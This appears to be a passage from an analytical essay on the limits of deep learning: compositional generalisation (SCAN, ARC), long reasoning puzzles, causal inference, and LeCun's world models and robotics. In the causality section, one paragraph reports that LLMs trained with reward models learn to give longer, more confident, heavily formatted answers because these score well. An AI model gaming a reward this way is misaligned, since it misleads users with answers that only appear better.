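Gradient descent explains this mistake. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the input for the last digit was zero throughout training. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so the weights on that input never changed. The networks learned that the last digit of the answer was always 0, and turning 1111 (15) into 1110 (14) is consistent with the training examples. People prefer the rule "copy the number" because of their own inductive bias, since the examples don't favour it.

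Marcus concluded that networks can fill in gaps between their training examples but can't go beyond them. He expected the same problem in planning and controlling movement. He also thought that common-sense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, were essentially out of reach for deep learning.

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues distinguished recognising patterns from building models that explain them. They thought networks lacked causal models, compositionality, the ability to learn how to learn, and an infant's basic understanding of objects and other minds.

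One example from Lake and colleagues was Frostbite, a 1983 video game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. A DeepMind network trained on the equivalent of 924 hours of play scored less than 10% as well as a professional player who had practised for about two hours. Later versions nearly matched the professional, but only with far more play than a person needs. Two of Lake's group watched two minutes of expert play and matched the professional's score within 20 minutes. They predicted that changing the colours or the goal would ruin the network's play unless engineers retrained it. A person can switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by just a little.

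One reviewer objected that people bring years of experience to a new game, whereas the network started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. They also thought future networks might acquire the missing abilities, so they were describing the systems of 2016, not a permanent limit.

### The SCAN commands

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) directly tested whether networks learn rules. Their SCAN data set has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, each standing for a sequence of actions. For instance, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. They trained 180 variants of the recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and was then the leading method for machine translation. For each test, they held back different commands from training.

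| Commands held back for the test | Best score |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Every command that needs more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| Every combination that uses the command "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Every combination that uses "jump" | 1.2% |

The networks did well on new commands that resembled ones they had seen. One network scored about 93% after seeing only 4% of the commands. The results for "turn left" and "jump" differ because the networks had seen the action of turning left in many commands, such as "walk left", but had seen jumping only in response to the single word "jump". A learner with the rule "to do x twice, do x and then do x again" wouldn't need any other examples of jumping.

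It is arguably unfair to expect a network to guess that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so Lake and Baroni added some combinations with "jump" to the training. The score rose to 38.3% with eight of these combinations and to 88.4% with 32. The networks were picking up the pattern gradually rather than learning a rule that would apply to every case at once. Oddly, a network that had mastered "jump right and turn left twice" failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left".

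The same thing happened in translation. A network was trained on a thousand copies of "I am daxy" with its French translation, then tested on eight simple variations, such as "he is daxy" and "you are not daxy". It translated only one correctly. It translated all eight correctly when "daxy" was replaced with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions in the training data.

In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), João Loula, Lake and Baroni tested networks by rearranging familiar words instead of introducing a new one, and again found that the networks didn't learn to compose. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a test of convolutional networks, the kind best known for recognising images. They did better, but their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they hadn't fully mastered any of the rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that SCAN doesn't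 necessarily test for strong generalisation.

### A network trained to compose

In 2023 the same two researchers showed that different training could largely solve the "jump" problem. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained an ordinary transformer, with only 1.4 million weights and no added rules, on 100,000 small puzzles, each in its own invented language. In each puzzle, the network saw some instructions with their meanings, then had to give the meanings of new instructions. Memorising the words didn't help because they meant something different each time, so the network had to learn how to work out a language from a few examples.

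They then froze the network's weights and tested it and 25 people on a new language. In one version, "dax" meant a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" meant "repeat three times", so "dax fep" meant three red circles. "Kiki" swapped the order of what came before and after it. After 14 examples, people gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%.

This close match is less impressive than it looks, because Lake and Baroni had trained the network to make typical human mistakes about as often as people do. But when they took the network's top choice each time, the best version they trained made no mistakes. On SCAN's "jump" test, a transformer got 99.27% of the commands wrong with ordinary training and 0.22% wrong with the new training.

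So a network can learn to compose without any built-in symbols. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* also reports that networks trained on many tasks could combine rules correctly in new tasks and, like people, did better when related examples came in blocks.

But the 2023 network got all of SCAN's longer sequences wrong, and it failed completely on three kinds of new sentence structure in another benchmark. Lake and Baroni concluded that this training works only when the new problem resembles the practice problems. They admit that no child learns from thousands of invented grammars, but suggest that people may also get better at composing through practice. Ordinary text may give LLMs some such practice, because writers often define a term and then use it in new sentences. In preliminary experiments, however, Lake and Baroni found signs that GPT-4 still had trouble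 with systematicity.

### Long puzzles

Length was also a problem for reasoning models. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that could be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

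Claude solved the puzzle with five disks almost every time. From about seven or eight disks, the models' accuracy fell towards zero. They also reasoned less as they approached that point, although they could have continued for much longer. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle made no real difference. In another puzzle, three actors and their agents must cross a river in a boat that holds two people, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. The solution takes only 11 moves, but Claude usually broke the rules after about four.

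In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) found a serious error. Models had lost marks for failing to solve river puzzles that were impossible because they had six or more pairs and a boat for three. Lawsen also noted that models sometimes stopped writing out moves to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program to print the solution for 15 disks, several models were right nearly every time in a small number of trials. Writing out the 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that the Apple team allowed.

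Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the impossible puzzles and the towers with more than 12 disks. They replied that lack of space couldn't explain the other failures, since models typically made their first mistake on the eight-disk tower at around move 40. They also reran DeepSeek-R1 without randomness in its choice of tokens, and it still failed at eight disks.

This rules out unlucky random choices, but small errors could still add up. A model that makes the right move 99% of the time will complete 31 moves about 73% of the time, but 255 moves only 8% of the time. People would also make slips in writing out 255 moves, but Shojaee and colleagues didn't test them. Lawsen's test has a weakness too, because the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook programming exercise and the models could have remembered the program. Small errors are a weaker explanation for the failure on the river puzzle, which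 takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger versions of that puzzle are rare on the web. If so, this is the kind of failure outside the training data that Marcus predicted.

Several of the other predicted failures have disappeared. LLMs can answer the question about the polyester salad and can use a word like "schmister" after reading its definition. A user can also give them a new goal in a sentence, without retraining them.

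Models still struggled with long problems into 2025, at least when they had to write out every step themselves, but the evidence from 2026 is much more favourable. METR's time horizons have lengthened to many hours, and a single wrong step would have invalidated the very long Riemann proof. But a proof checker lets a model find and repair its mistakes as it works, so these proofs don't show how far a network could get without one.

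### Whether a network with tools is a hybrid

Critics who wanted AI to use symbols can claim some credit for such systems. Marcus compared deep learning to a power screwdriver, one tool among several, and wanted to combine it with symbolic AI. The formula f = ma works for any mass and acceleration, including values nobody has tried, and a line in a computer program is general in the same way.

An LLM gains this advantage when it writes a program and runs it. The software that runs the program follows explicit rules and handles 15 disks as reliably as three. In that sense, the whole system is a hybrid of a neural network and symbolic software. Training often uses symbolic tools too, such as proof checkers or software tests that determine the reward.

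But the division of work differs from the one Marcus suggested in 2018, in which networks would handle perception and the symbolic part would handle inference and abstraction. When an LLM proves a theorem in Lean, the network chooses the strategy and writes the steps, and Lean checks that each one follows. Nobody had to write rules for telling a promising approach from a hopeless one. Networks learned to use Lean and programming languages, which people had built for their own use.

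Shojaee and colleagues object that using tools isn't reasoning. They compare the situation to a mathematics exam in which students must work by hand, because the teacher already has the answers and wants to know what the students understand. This is a good reason to test networks without tools when the aim is to learn what they can do alone. Shojaee and colleagues also doubted that a model that can't reliably follow a sequence of steps could write complex code, but models' later progress in programming has largely answered that doubt.

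Whether a machine counts as AGI depends on what the whole machine can do. The definition of HLMI refers to "unaided machines", meaning machines without human help, and it doesn't forbid them to run programs. So a network that runs programs counts as deep learning with suitable additions rather than scaling alone, and it gives the critics part of what they asked for. The critics would have a stronger case if further progress required variables built into the networks themselves, or rules about the world that engineers write by hand.

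### What statistical learning can produce

Tools don't explain how a network that learned from statistics can write a sensible program. Fodor and Pylyshyn complained that the neural-network approach "treats learning as basically a sort of statistical modeling". Rothschild (2026) defends this kind of learning in *The New Associationism*. Associationism is the old view that people and animals learn by gradually adjusting the links between their experiences, as when Pavlov's dogs came to expect food at the sound of a bell.

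Rothschild argues that most of AI's successes come from one kind of learning, in which a system gradually corrects its guesses towards a target. The ingenuity is in finding suitable targets. For an LLM, the target is the next word. To train an image generator, engineers add random noise to pictures and have a network predict the noise. The network can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a new picture appears. In chess, a win or a loss comes too late to show which moves were good, so engineers train a network to predict how promising each position is, using its own estimates from later in the game as targets.

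In 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were "principled reasons" why such networks couldn't explain structured thinking. Rothschild thinks this is no longer plausible. He distinguishes the slow process of training from what the finished network does, which can look much more like reasoning than like conditioning. Lake and Baroni's 2023 network, for instance, trained slowly but could then work out a new language from a few examples without changing its weights. So a network that learned by statistical means isn't necessarily limited to tracking frequencies.

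Rothschild accepts that a network's design matters as well as its learning, as the inductive bias of image networks shows. He also accepts that today's deep networks don't discover Newton's laws from data about moving objects, even when they have plenty of it. People may also be born with biases about number, space and other minds, and the success of AI doesn't count against that. His main argument still stands if all of this is true, because it is about what gradual learning can achieve, not how little structure it needs.

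### Pearl's three levels

There is one limit on learning from statistics that applies to every method. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of questions about causes:

1. **Association:** How likely is recovery among patients who took the drug? In symbols, this is P(recovery | drug).
2. **Intervention:** How likely would recovery be if we gave everyone the drug? Pearl writes this as P(recovery | do(drug)).
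3. **Counterfactuals:** Would this patient, who took the drug and died, have lived without it?

The first two questions can have very different answers. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, and its doctors mostly gave the drug to the severely ill.

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Severe cases | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
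| All patients | 290 of 500 (58%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |

Patients who took the drug did worse overall, but in both groups the drug raised the recovery rate by 10 percentage points. Severity is a confounder, something that affects both who gets the drug and who recovers. If nothing else affects both, we can correct for it by weighting each group by its share of all patients, which here is half:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%

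Without the drug, the same calculation gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%. The drug helps.

Now suppose that doctors chose who got the drug by tossing a coin, and that nurses recorded severity a week later. The same table would then mean that the drug had made many patients severely ill. If everyone got it, 58% would recover instead of 72%. The records are identical in both stories, so no method could work out from them alone whether the drug helps or harms, even with a million more records of the same kind. To find out, one has to know something about how the data came about, or run an experiment.

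Counterfactual questions are harder still. If 70% of patients in a perfect trial recovered with the drug and 60% without it, the results would fit two cases equally well. The drug might save 10 patients in every 100 and harm none, or it might save 40 and kill 30 who would otherwise have recovered.

### Whether this limits language models

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that any system that learns only from observational data, including nearly all current LLMs, is "provably restricted to Level 1 inference". He connects this limit with practical failures. For instance, a network that diagnoses disease from chest X-rays may rely on a hospital's watermark because that hospital treats sicker patients, and then fail at other hospitals. One remedy he recommends is a good idea, but is still a way of training a network: use data from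 several hospitals and keep only the patterns that hold in all of them.

His conclusion about LLMs doesn't follow from the mathematics. The impossibility applies to a learner that has records like those in the table and no other causal knowledge. But an LLM's training text includes the results of experiments. Someone who reads that 70% of patients recovered with a drug in a randomised trial, compared with 60% on a placebo, learns about the effect of an intervention without having to intervene. The text also includes background knowledge needed to interpret other data, such as the fact that doctors tend to give strong drugs to the sickest patients.

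Fokoué would say that a model which repeats such findings is reproducing regularities in its training data without understanding causes. This may be true of some answers, but most people also know about the effects of drugs only from what they have read or heard. A better test is whether a model can work out the effect of an intervention when no text states the answer.

Agents can also run their own experiments. An agent that suspects a line of code is causing a crash can change only that line and run the program again, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense. Reinforcement learning likewise depends on trying actions and seeing what follows. So these systems no longer learn only from observation. Experiments on software are quick and cheap, though, while experiments on patients or economies can take years and are sometimes unethical.

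An experiment can also reveal what causes something other than the outcome that matters. Developers often train LLMs with a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer. Fokoué describes how LLMs learn to write longer, more confident and more heavily formatted answers because these score well. The LLM has found a real cause of high scores by trial and error, but longer and more confident answers aren't necessarily better.

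## Whether intelligence needs a model of the physical world

A software agent can learn by trial and error because it can test a change to a program in seconds, but a robot can't drop a thousand glasses to learn how to carry one. Yann LeCun thinks people and animals manage without such trials because they have a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen around them, including the effects of their own actions. He doesn't believe LLMs have one or will acquire one by getting bigger. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist and raised a reported $1 billion for Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), a company that builds world models instead of chatbots.

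### LeCun's argument

LeCun has made his case in many talks, and it comes down to three premises:

1. To act well, a system has to predict the consequences of its actions.
2. The physical world supplies data that are continuous, high-dimensional and noisy.
3. Models that generate their output piece by piece, as LLMs do with text, can't handle such data.

If all three are true, no LLM will ever act well in the physical world, whatever its size.

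Physical data such as video is harder to predict than text. An LLM predicts text by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which might have 100,000 entries. A video frame of only 256 by 256 colour pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and any of them could change in the next frame, so there are too many possible frames to list. A network that instead makes one best guess for every pixel can blend different outcomes into an impossible frame. If a ball on a ridge might roll left or right, the guess with the lowest average squared error shows a faint ball on each side.

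At Davos in January 2026, LeCun said that generative architectures "do not work with this kind of data", according to The Indian Express' *‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun calls AGI overrated*. That is too strong, because image and video generators avoid the two faint balls by producing one plausible outcome at a time. A more defensible premise is that generating every detail wastes computation that a planner needs, and experiments with robots can test that.

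The premise about prediction also needs qualifying, because a system can act without making an explicit prediction. A practised catcher doesn't work out where the ball will land before moving. Likewise, a network can go straight from a camera image to a movement, with whatever prediction it needs implicit in its weights. Many robotics groups are developing networks of this kind, called vision-language-action models. LeCun also says that LLMs cannot predict the consequences of actions at all. That is hard to reconcile with agents that complete programming jobs lasting hours, so the serious dispute is about predicting consequences in the physical world.

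### A child's eyes and the internet's text

LeCun's best-known evidence is a comparison of quantities. In a February 2026 keynote in India, reported in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he put all public text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes. He said this was roughly the visual information a child receives in its first four years, or about 30 minutes of uploads to YouTube. If the child is awake for 11 hours a day, the rate works out as follows:

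4 years × 365 days × 11 hours ≈ 16,000 hours ≈ 58 million seconds

10¹⁴ bytes ÷ 58 million seconds ≈ 1.7 million bytes per second

This is about the rate of a high-quality video stream, so the estimate is reasonable. If users upload 500 hours of video a minute, they upload 15,000 hours in half an hour, so the YouTube figure fits too. The text comes to about 17 trillion words at six bytes each. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 380,000 years to read it.

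LeCun's numbers don't support his conclusion that training only on text can't produce human-level intelligence. By his count, a four-year-old has seen as much data as a chatbot is trained on, so quantity can't explain why the child understands cups and stairs better. Byte counts also don't measure how much there is to learn. A child who stares at a bedroom wall for an hour takes in 6 billion bytes by this count, while Newton's laws of motion fit into a few hundred. Children who are born blind receive almost none of this visual data, yet they grow up as intelligent as anyone else.

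LeCun's argument would be stronger if it relied on the kind of data children learn from. Blind children still learn by touching things, moving about and finding out what happens, and people rarely write down what they learn that way, such as how hard to grip a wet plate. This is a plausible reason to expect gaps in a model trained only on text. It applies less to the leading models of 2026, which are also trained on images.

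### Predicting a summary of the scene

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of a video's next frame instead of the frame itself. The summary is a list of numbers that the network learns to compute. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a field, where the path of a moving object is worth predicting but the exact position of every blade of grass isn't. A model that has to produce pixels must predict both.

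Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a particularly simple version, which LeCun co-wrote. It has two networks. The encoder turns each frame into a summary z, and the predictor takes the current summary and an action and estimates the next summary, ẑ. Gradient descent trains both at once to reduce

loss = (distance between ẑ and z)² + λ × (penalty for badly spread summaries)

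Without the penalty, the encoder could give every frame the same summary, which would make prediction perfect but useless. This failure is known as collapse. The penalty forces the summaries of different frames to spread out in a bell-shaped cloud, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

To plan, the system encodes pictures of the present scene and the goal. It predicts the results of many sequences of actions, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the encoded goal, and tries variations on them. Then it carries out the first action or two and plans again from a new picture. The model built by Maes and colleagues has only 15 million weights and trains in a few hours on one graphics chip, but they tested it only on simulated tasks, such as pushing a T-shaped block into position.

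A model that ignores whatever is hard to predict can miss something important. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *H-JEPA* with videos of robot arms in many different rooms. The easiest thing to predict was that the room would stay the same, so the model's summaries of the video described the room and left out the arm, and its plans were worthless. They fixed this by also requiring the model to infer, from two successive summaries, which action came between them. In one of their simulations, the more abstract summaries lost the position of an object that sometimes jumped to a random place. This was useful because the object was only a distraction, but a pedestrian who might step into the road is also hard to predict, and a model could leave them out too.

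A car in that situation would need to track several possible futures. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), researchers have built a JEPA that represents this uncertainty, but have tested it only in theory and on toy problems.

### An objection to LLMs

A JEPA is itself a deep learning system, and both of its parts are often transformers. *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022), a summary of LeCun's position paper, says that he wants every module of the system to be differentiable, meaning that gradients can pass through it, and many of the modules to be trainable. He objects to LLMs as the route to human-level AI. If JEPAs reached human-level AI, that would confirm that deep learning with suitable additions is enough.

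They also seem to benefit from scaling. In *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), a team at Meta trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion weights on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. As computation increased, prediction error fell along a smooth curve, much as it does for LLMs, and planning succeeded more often. Models with fewer than 2 billion weights often opened the robot's gripper by accident and dropped the object, while larger models kept hold of it.

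LeCun's criticism has also narrowed. According to a report listed by French Tech Journal, he and Gary Marcus say they meant a "pure LLM" when they spoke of the limits of LLMs. Few leading systems still fit that description, now that developers add images, reinforcement learning and tools.

### JEPAs on real robots

The main experiment on real robots used V-JEPA 2. Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding patches of each clip and having the network predict summaries of the hidden patches. By the calculation above, that much video is over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the arm's movements. They tested the system on arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data and compared it with Octo,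 a vision-language-action model that learns by imitating demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

Each figure is an average over ten attempts in each laboratory. The robot had a lot of help from people. For the pick-and-place tasks, they gave it pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the goal, which may be why it did better at these than at grasping alone. The team also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

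The same team tested the claim that generating video wastes effort. They adapted Cosmos, a video generator, to plan the robot's actions in the same way. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never managed to pick up an object and place it. This supports the weaker form of LeCun's premise. But as far as the team knew, nobody had used Cosmos to control a robot before, so specialists might get better results from it.

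Without the intermediate pictures, V-JEPA 2's success rate at pick-and-place fell to zero. To move a cup, the arm must first reach for it, which can make the scene look less like the goal, and the planner rejected movements that did this. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) addressed this by adding a second model that predicts in larger steps. This model chooses an intermediate state, and the original one plans the small movements to reach it. With one picture of the goal, the robot then placed a cup correctly in 70% of 50 attempts and a box in 60%.

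The strongest vision-language-action model in that comparison, π0.5, scored 68% with the cup and 36% with the box. It received its goals in words, so the test conditions weren't quite the same for both models. Still, the world model had learned from about a 77th as much data, which supports LeCun's approach. But π0.5 did as well with the cup without planning by explicit prediction, which is evidence against his stronger claim.

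### The work of AMI Labs

French Tech Journal's list credits the 70% result to AMI Labs, but the paper gives the researchers' affiliations as Meta and several universities. AMI Labs' own published work is at an earlier stage. H-JEPA, from October 2026, stacks several JEPAs so that each predicts further ahead than the one below, using a more abstract summary. In a simulated maze, the upper levels kept track of a four-legged robot's location and discarded the position of its legs. Using three levels raised the robot's success rate from 18% to 73% and reduced the computation needed for planning. On a block-pushing task, though, three levels did poorly, probably because the training clips were too short.

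Zhang and colleagues also used recordings of real robots, but only to compare the model's planned paths with those human operators had taken. They name controlling a physical robot as a next step.

LeCun and Randall Balestriero published another study on 29 October. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve...* (Cadot, 2026) reports their claim that a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. That would be a striking gain in efficiency, but it wouldn't show that the model can use that picture. AMI Labs is about a year old, so its lack of a working robot is weak evidence about whether the approach will succeed. Without one, though, the approach's advantage over the alternatives is still mostly a prediction.

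Other groups are making quick progress in simulation. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which represents a scene as separate objects, succeeded in 86.1% of tasks with a simulated arm, compared with 35.2% for a newer version of V-JEPA 2. Lake and colleagues argued in 2016 that networks lacked an infant's understanding of objects, and this result suggests that such an understanding helps.

### The teenager and the robotaxi

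Two days after the announcement that Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that it was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" (NDTV, 2026). He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, and companies have billions of hours of data, yet nobody has level-5 autonomy, meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. He added that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do without training.

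One reader replied that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. At 14 waking hours a day, that is about 87,000 hours of watching things move, judging distances and guessing what other people will do. The 20 hours of lessons only teach the teenager to apply all this to a car. The reply is correct, and it counters the suggestion that people learn such skills from almost nothing. But it fits LeCun's view that the lessons can be so short because the teenager already has a world model. New drivers are also not very good, and crash much more often than experienced ones.

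Self-driving cars already carry paying customers. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports the analysis, which is the company's own but covers hundreds of times the distance a person typically drives in a lifetime.

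On 11 November, however, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

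A teenager in her first week of driving would know what a row of patrol cars across the road means. So LeCun is right that self-driving cars lack an understanding most people have, and that level 5 autonomy doesn't exist. But the safety record shows how much the cars can do without that understanding. Unusual situations are rare, and the accidents people cause when tired, drunk or distracted offset their advantage in handling them. Whether the cars drive "as well as people" depends on whether one compares the number of injuries or the kinds of mistakes.

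The comparison of 20 hours with billions concerns how efficiently machines learn, not how capable they can become. A company needs to train its driving system only once and can then copy it into every car. Slow learning is a much bigger handicap in work where data are scarce or every case is different. The example is also a poor test of LLMs, because nobody has tried to make a self-driving car by training a network on text alone.

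### Robots on unfamiliar tasks

LeCun's example of household robots has held up better. The most impressive results come from factories, where the work varies much less than it does in a kitchen. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

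*VLA-JEPA* (2026) adds a JEPA-style world model to a vision-language-action model and tests it on tasks closer to housework. VLA-JEPA, π0.5 and other models made ten attempts at each of three tasks that weren't in their training. Both VLA-JEPA and π0.5 moved bananas from a table to a bowl about half the time. With peaches, which are awkward to hold, the robot kept crossing the safety limits set for its movements. No model could put grapes on the top level of a shelf, and the training data contained no shelves.

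Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, but an eight-year-old would put the grapes on the shelf on the first try. Adding a world model didn't help here, so the result is evidence against the current versions of LeCun's approach as much as against rival approaches.

ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille* reports a different explanation for why robots lag behind from Vincent Mitchell of General Intuition, another company that builds world models. He mainly blames a lack of training data. LLMs had the whole internet to learn from, but there is no comparable record of robots' actions and their effects. His company is trying to fill the gap with recordings of video games, which show both players' actions and what happens as a result.

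If Mitchell is right, present methods might work once someone collects enough data. RoboJEPA was trained on 15,022 hours of data, far less than the 380,000 years of reading available to an LLM. But a four-year-old has been awake for only about 15,000 hours and is far more capable. Part of the difference must come from what evolution built into the child, and part from children choosing what to try next. More data could well make robots useful without making them learn as children do.

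### Whether AGI at a desk escapes the argument

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's definition of AGI leaves out physical tasks, so most of the evidence about driving and robots has no direct bearing on whether a system meets it. LeCun himself told his audience in India that LLMs are strong in areas where language supports reasoning, such as code, mathematics and law.

His explanation for this strength is less convincing. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that LLMs do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, according to IT之家's *"AI 教父"杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*. But Claude found the Riemann proof six weeks later, and nobody could have predicted its steps from earlier text, so Claude must have done more than continue a familiar pattern.

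Some of the argument still applies to office work. An architect has to picture how people will move through a building, and a safety inspector may have to judge from photographs whether scaffolding will hold. Managers have to predict how a team will react to a reorganisation, which is at least as noisy as a video, though it isn't physical. A system that failed at such judgements might miss the panel's threshold in many occupations. However, nobody has shown that learning from video would help a system predict a team's reaction to a reorganisation.

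HLMI can't avoid the problem this way, because it includes physical work. A machine that places a cup correctly seven times in ten is far from being able to do plumbing, and LeCun's evidence from robots is among the best reasons to expect HLMI well after AGI that is limited to desk work.

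## Whether current systems can learn new tasks as people do

People pick up new tasks from little experience and keep most of what they learn. A plumber who meets an unfamiliar boiler can usually work out how to repair it, and will repair the next one faster. Desk jobs require the same ability whenever a client, a rule or a piece of software changes. During 2026 AI systems became much better at picking up new tasks, but they still don't keep what they learn as people do.

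### Chollet's measure of intelligence

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. By this definition, if two students start with the same knowledge and practise a new skill for the same time, the one who becomes better at it is more intelligent.

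High skill alone doesn't show intelligence in this sense, because developers can produce skill without it in two ways. They can build in the answer. If an engineer solves an IQ-test problem and writes the solution as a program, the program passes the test, but the engineer did the thinking. Developers can also supply practically unlimited practice. For example, a program could play a video game using a huge table of situations, each listed with a good move, by looking up the entry most similar to the current screen. With enough entries, it could master the game without becoming any better at learning a different one.

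Chollet thought in 2019 that deep networks worked much like lookup tables. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and could beat top players. Within days of its opening to the public, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

He made the definition precise by measuring the length of programs. Let H(S) be the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and H(S | start) the length of what someone would still have to write if they already had the untrained system to work with. Then

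priors = (H(S) − H(S | start)) / H(S)

If the shortest solution takes 1,000 bits and the untrained system already contains 600 of them, its priors are 0.6. Chollet measures experience similarly, by how much relevant new information each step of practice provides. A system scores as more intelligent if it reaches the same skill with less priors and experience combined.

It also gets more credit for tasks where the simplest rule that fits the practice examples fails on later cases. Suppose a learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are "true". If −0.1 is also "true", that rule gets it wrong, but a learner that stored both examples and used the label of the nearer one would get it right.

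As with Legg and Hutter's measure, nobody can calculate these quantities exactly. But Chollet rejects their idea of a universal scale because he argues that human intelligence is specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. He therefore wants to compare machines with people on tasks that people can do, with both starting from similar knowledge.

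### One ARC puzzle

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is his attempt at such a test. Each puzzle has usually about three demonstrations, each showing an input grid of coloured squares and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver gets a new input and must draw the output grid, with the right size and every square correct. The puzzles use no words or pictures of real things. The only prior knowledge they require is the kind that psychologists think people are born with, about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

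In one puzzle, the output is whichever shape appears most often in the input. Suppose the first demonstration contains three blue crosses, two small red squares and a green line, and its output is one blue cross. The rule might be "keep the cross", "keep what is blue" or "keep the biggest shape". In the next demonstration, the output is a small yellow square, which appears four times among larger shapes. This rules out all three guesses and leaves counting as the obvious rule. The solver then counts the shapes in the test grid and draws the most common one.

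Every puzzle has a different rule, and the organisers keep some puzzles secret, so developers can't solve them in advance and store the answers.

### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs three versions of the test.

| Version | What it tests | People | AI at or near launch | Best AI results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Finding a rule from a few grids | At least one of three people with high IQs solved each puzzle | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 97.5% |
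| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with harder rules that interact | About 60% on average, though people solved every puzzle | Under 5% | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Learning an unfamiliar game without instructions | People solved every game | Under 1% | 81.2%, or 100% with fuller memory |

Larger pretraining runs barely raised scores on ARC-AGI-1, and GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. In 2025 the gains came from what ARC Prize (2025) calls refinement loops, in which a system proposes a rule, often as a short program, checks whether it reproduces the demonstrations, and revises it if it doesn't.

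Refinement also made good results cheaper. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 for about 20 cents a puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 competition and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. Her system used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, so a score is an incomplete measure of performance without the cost of achieving it.

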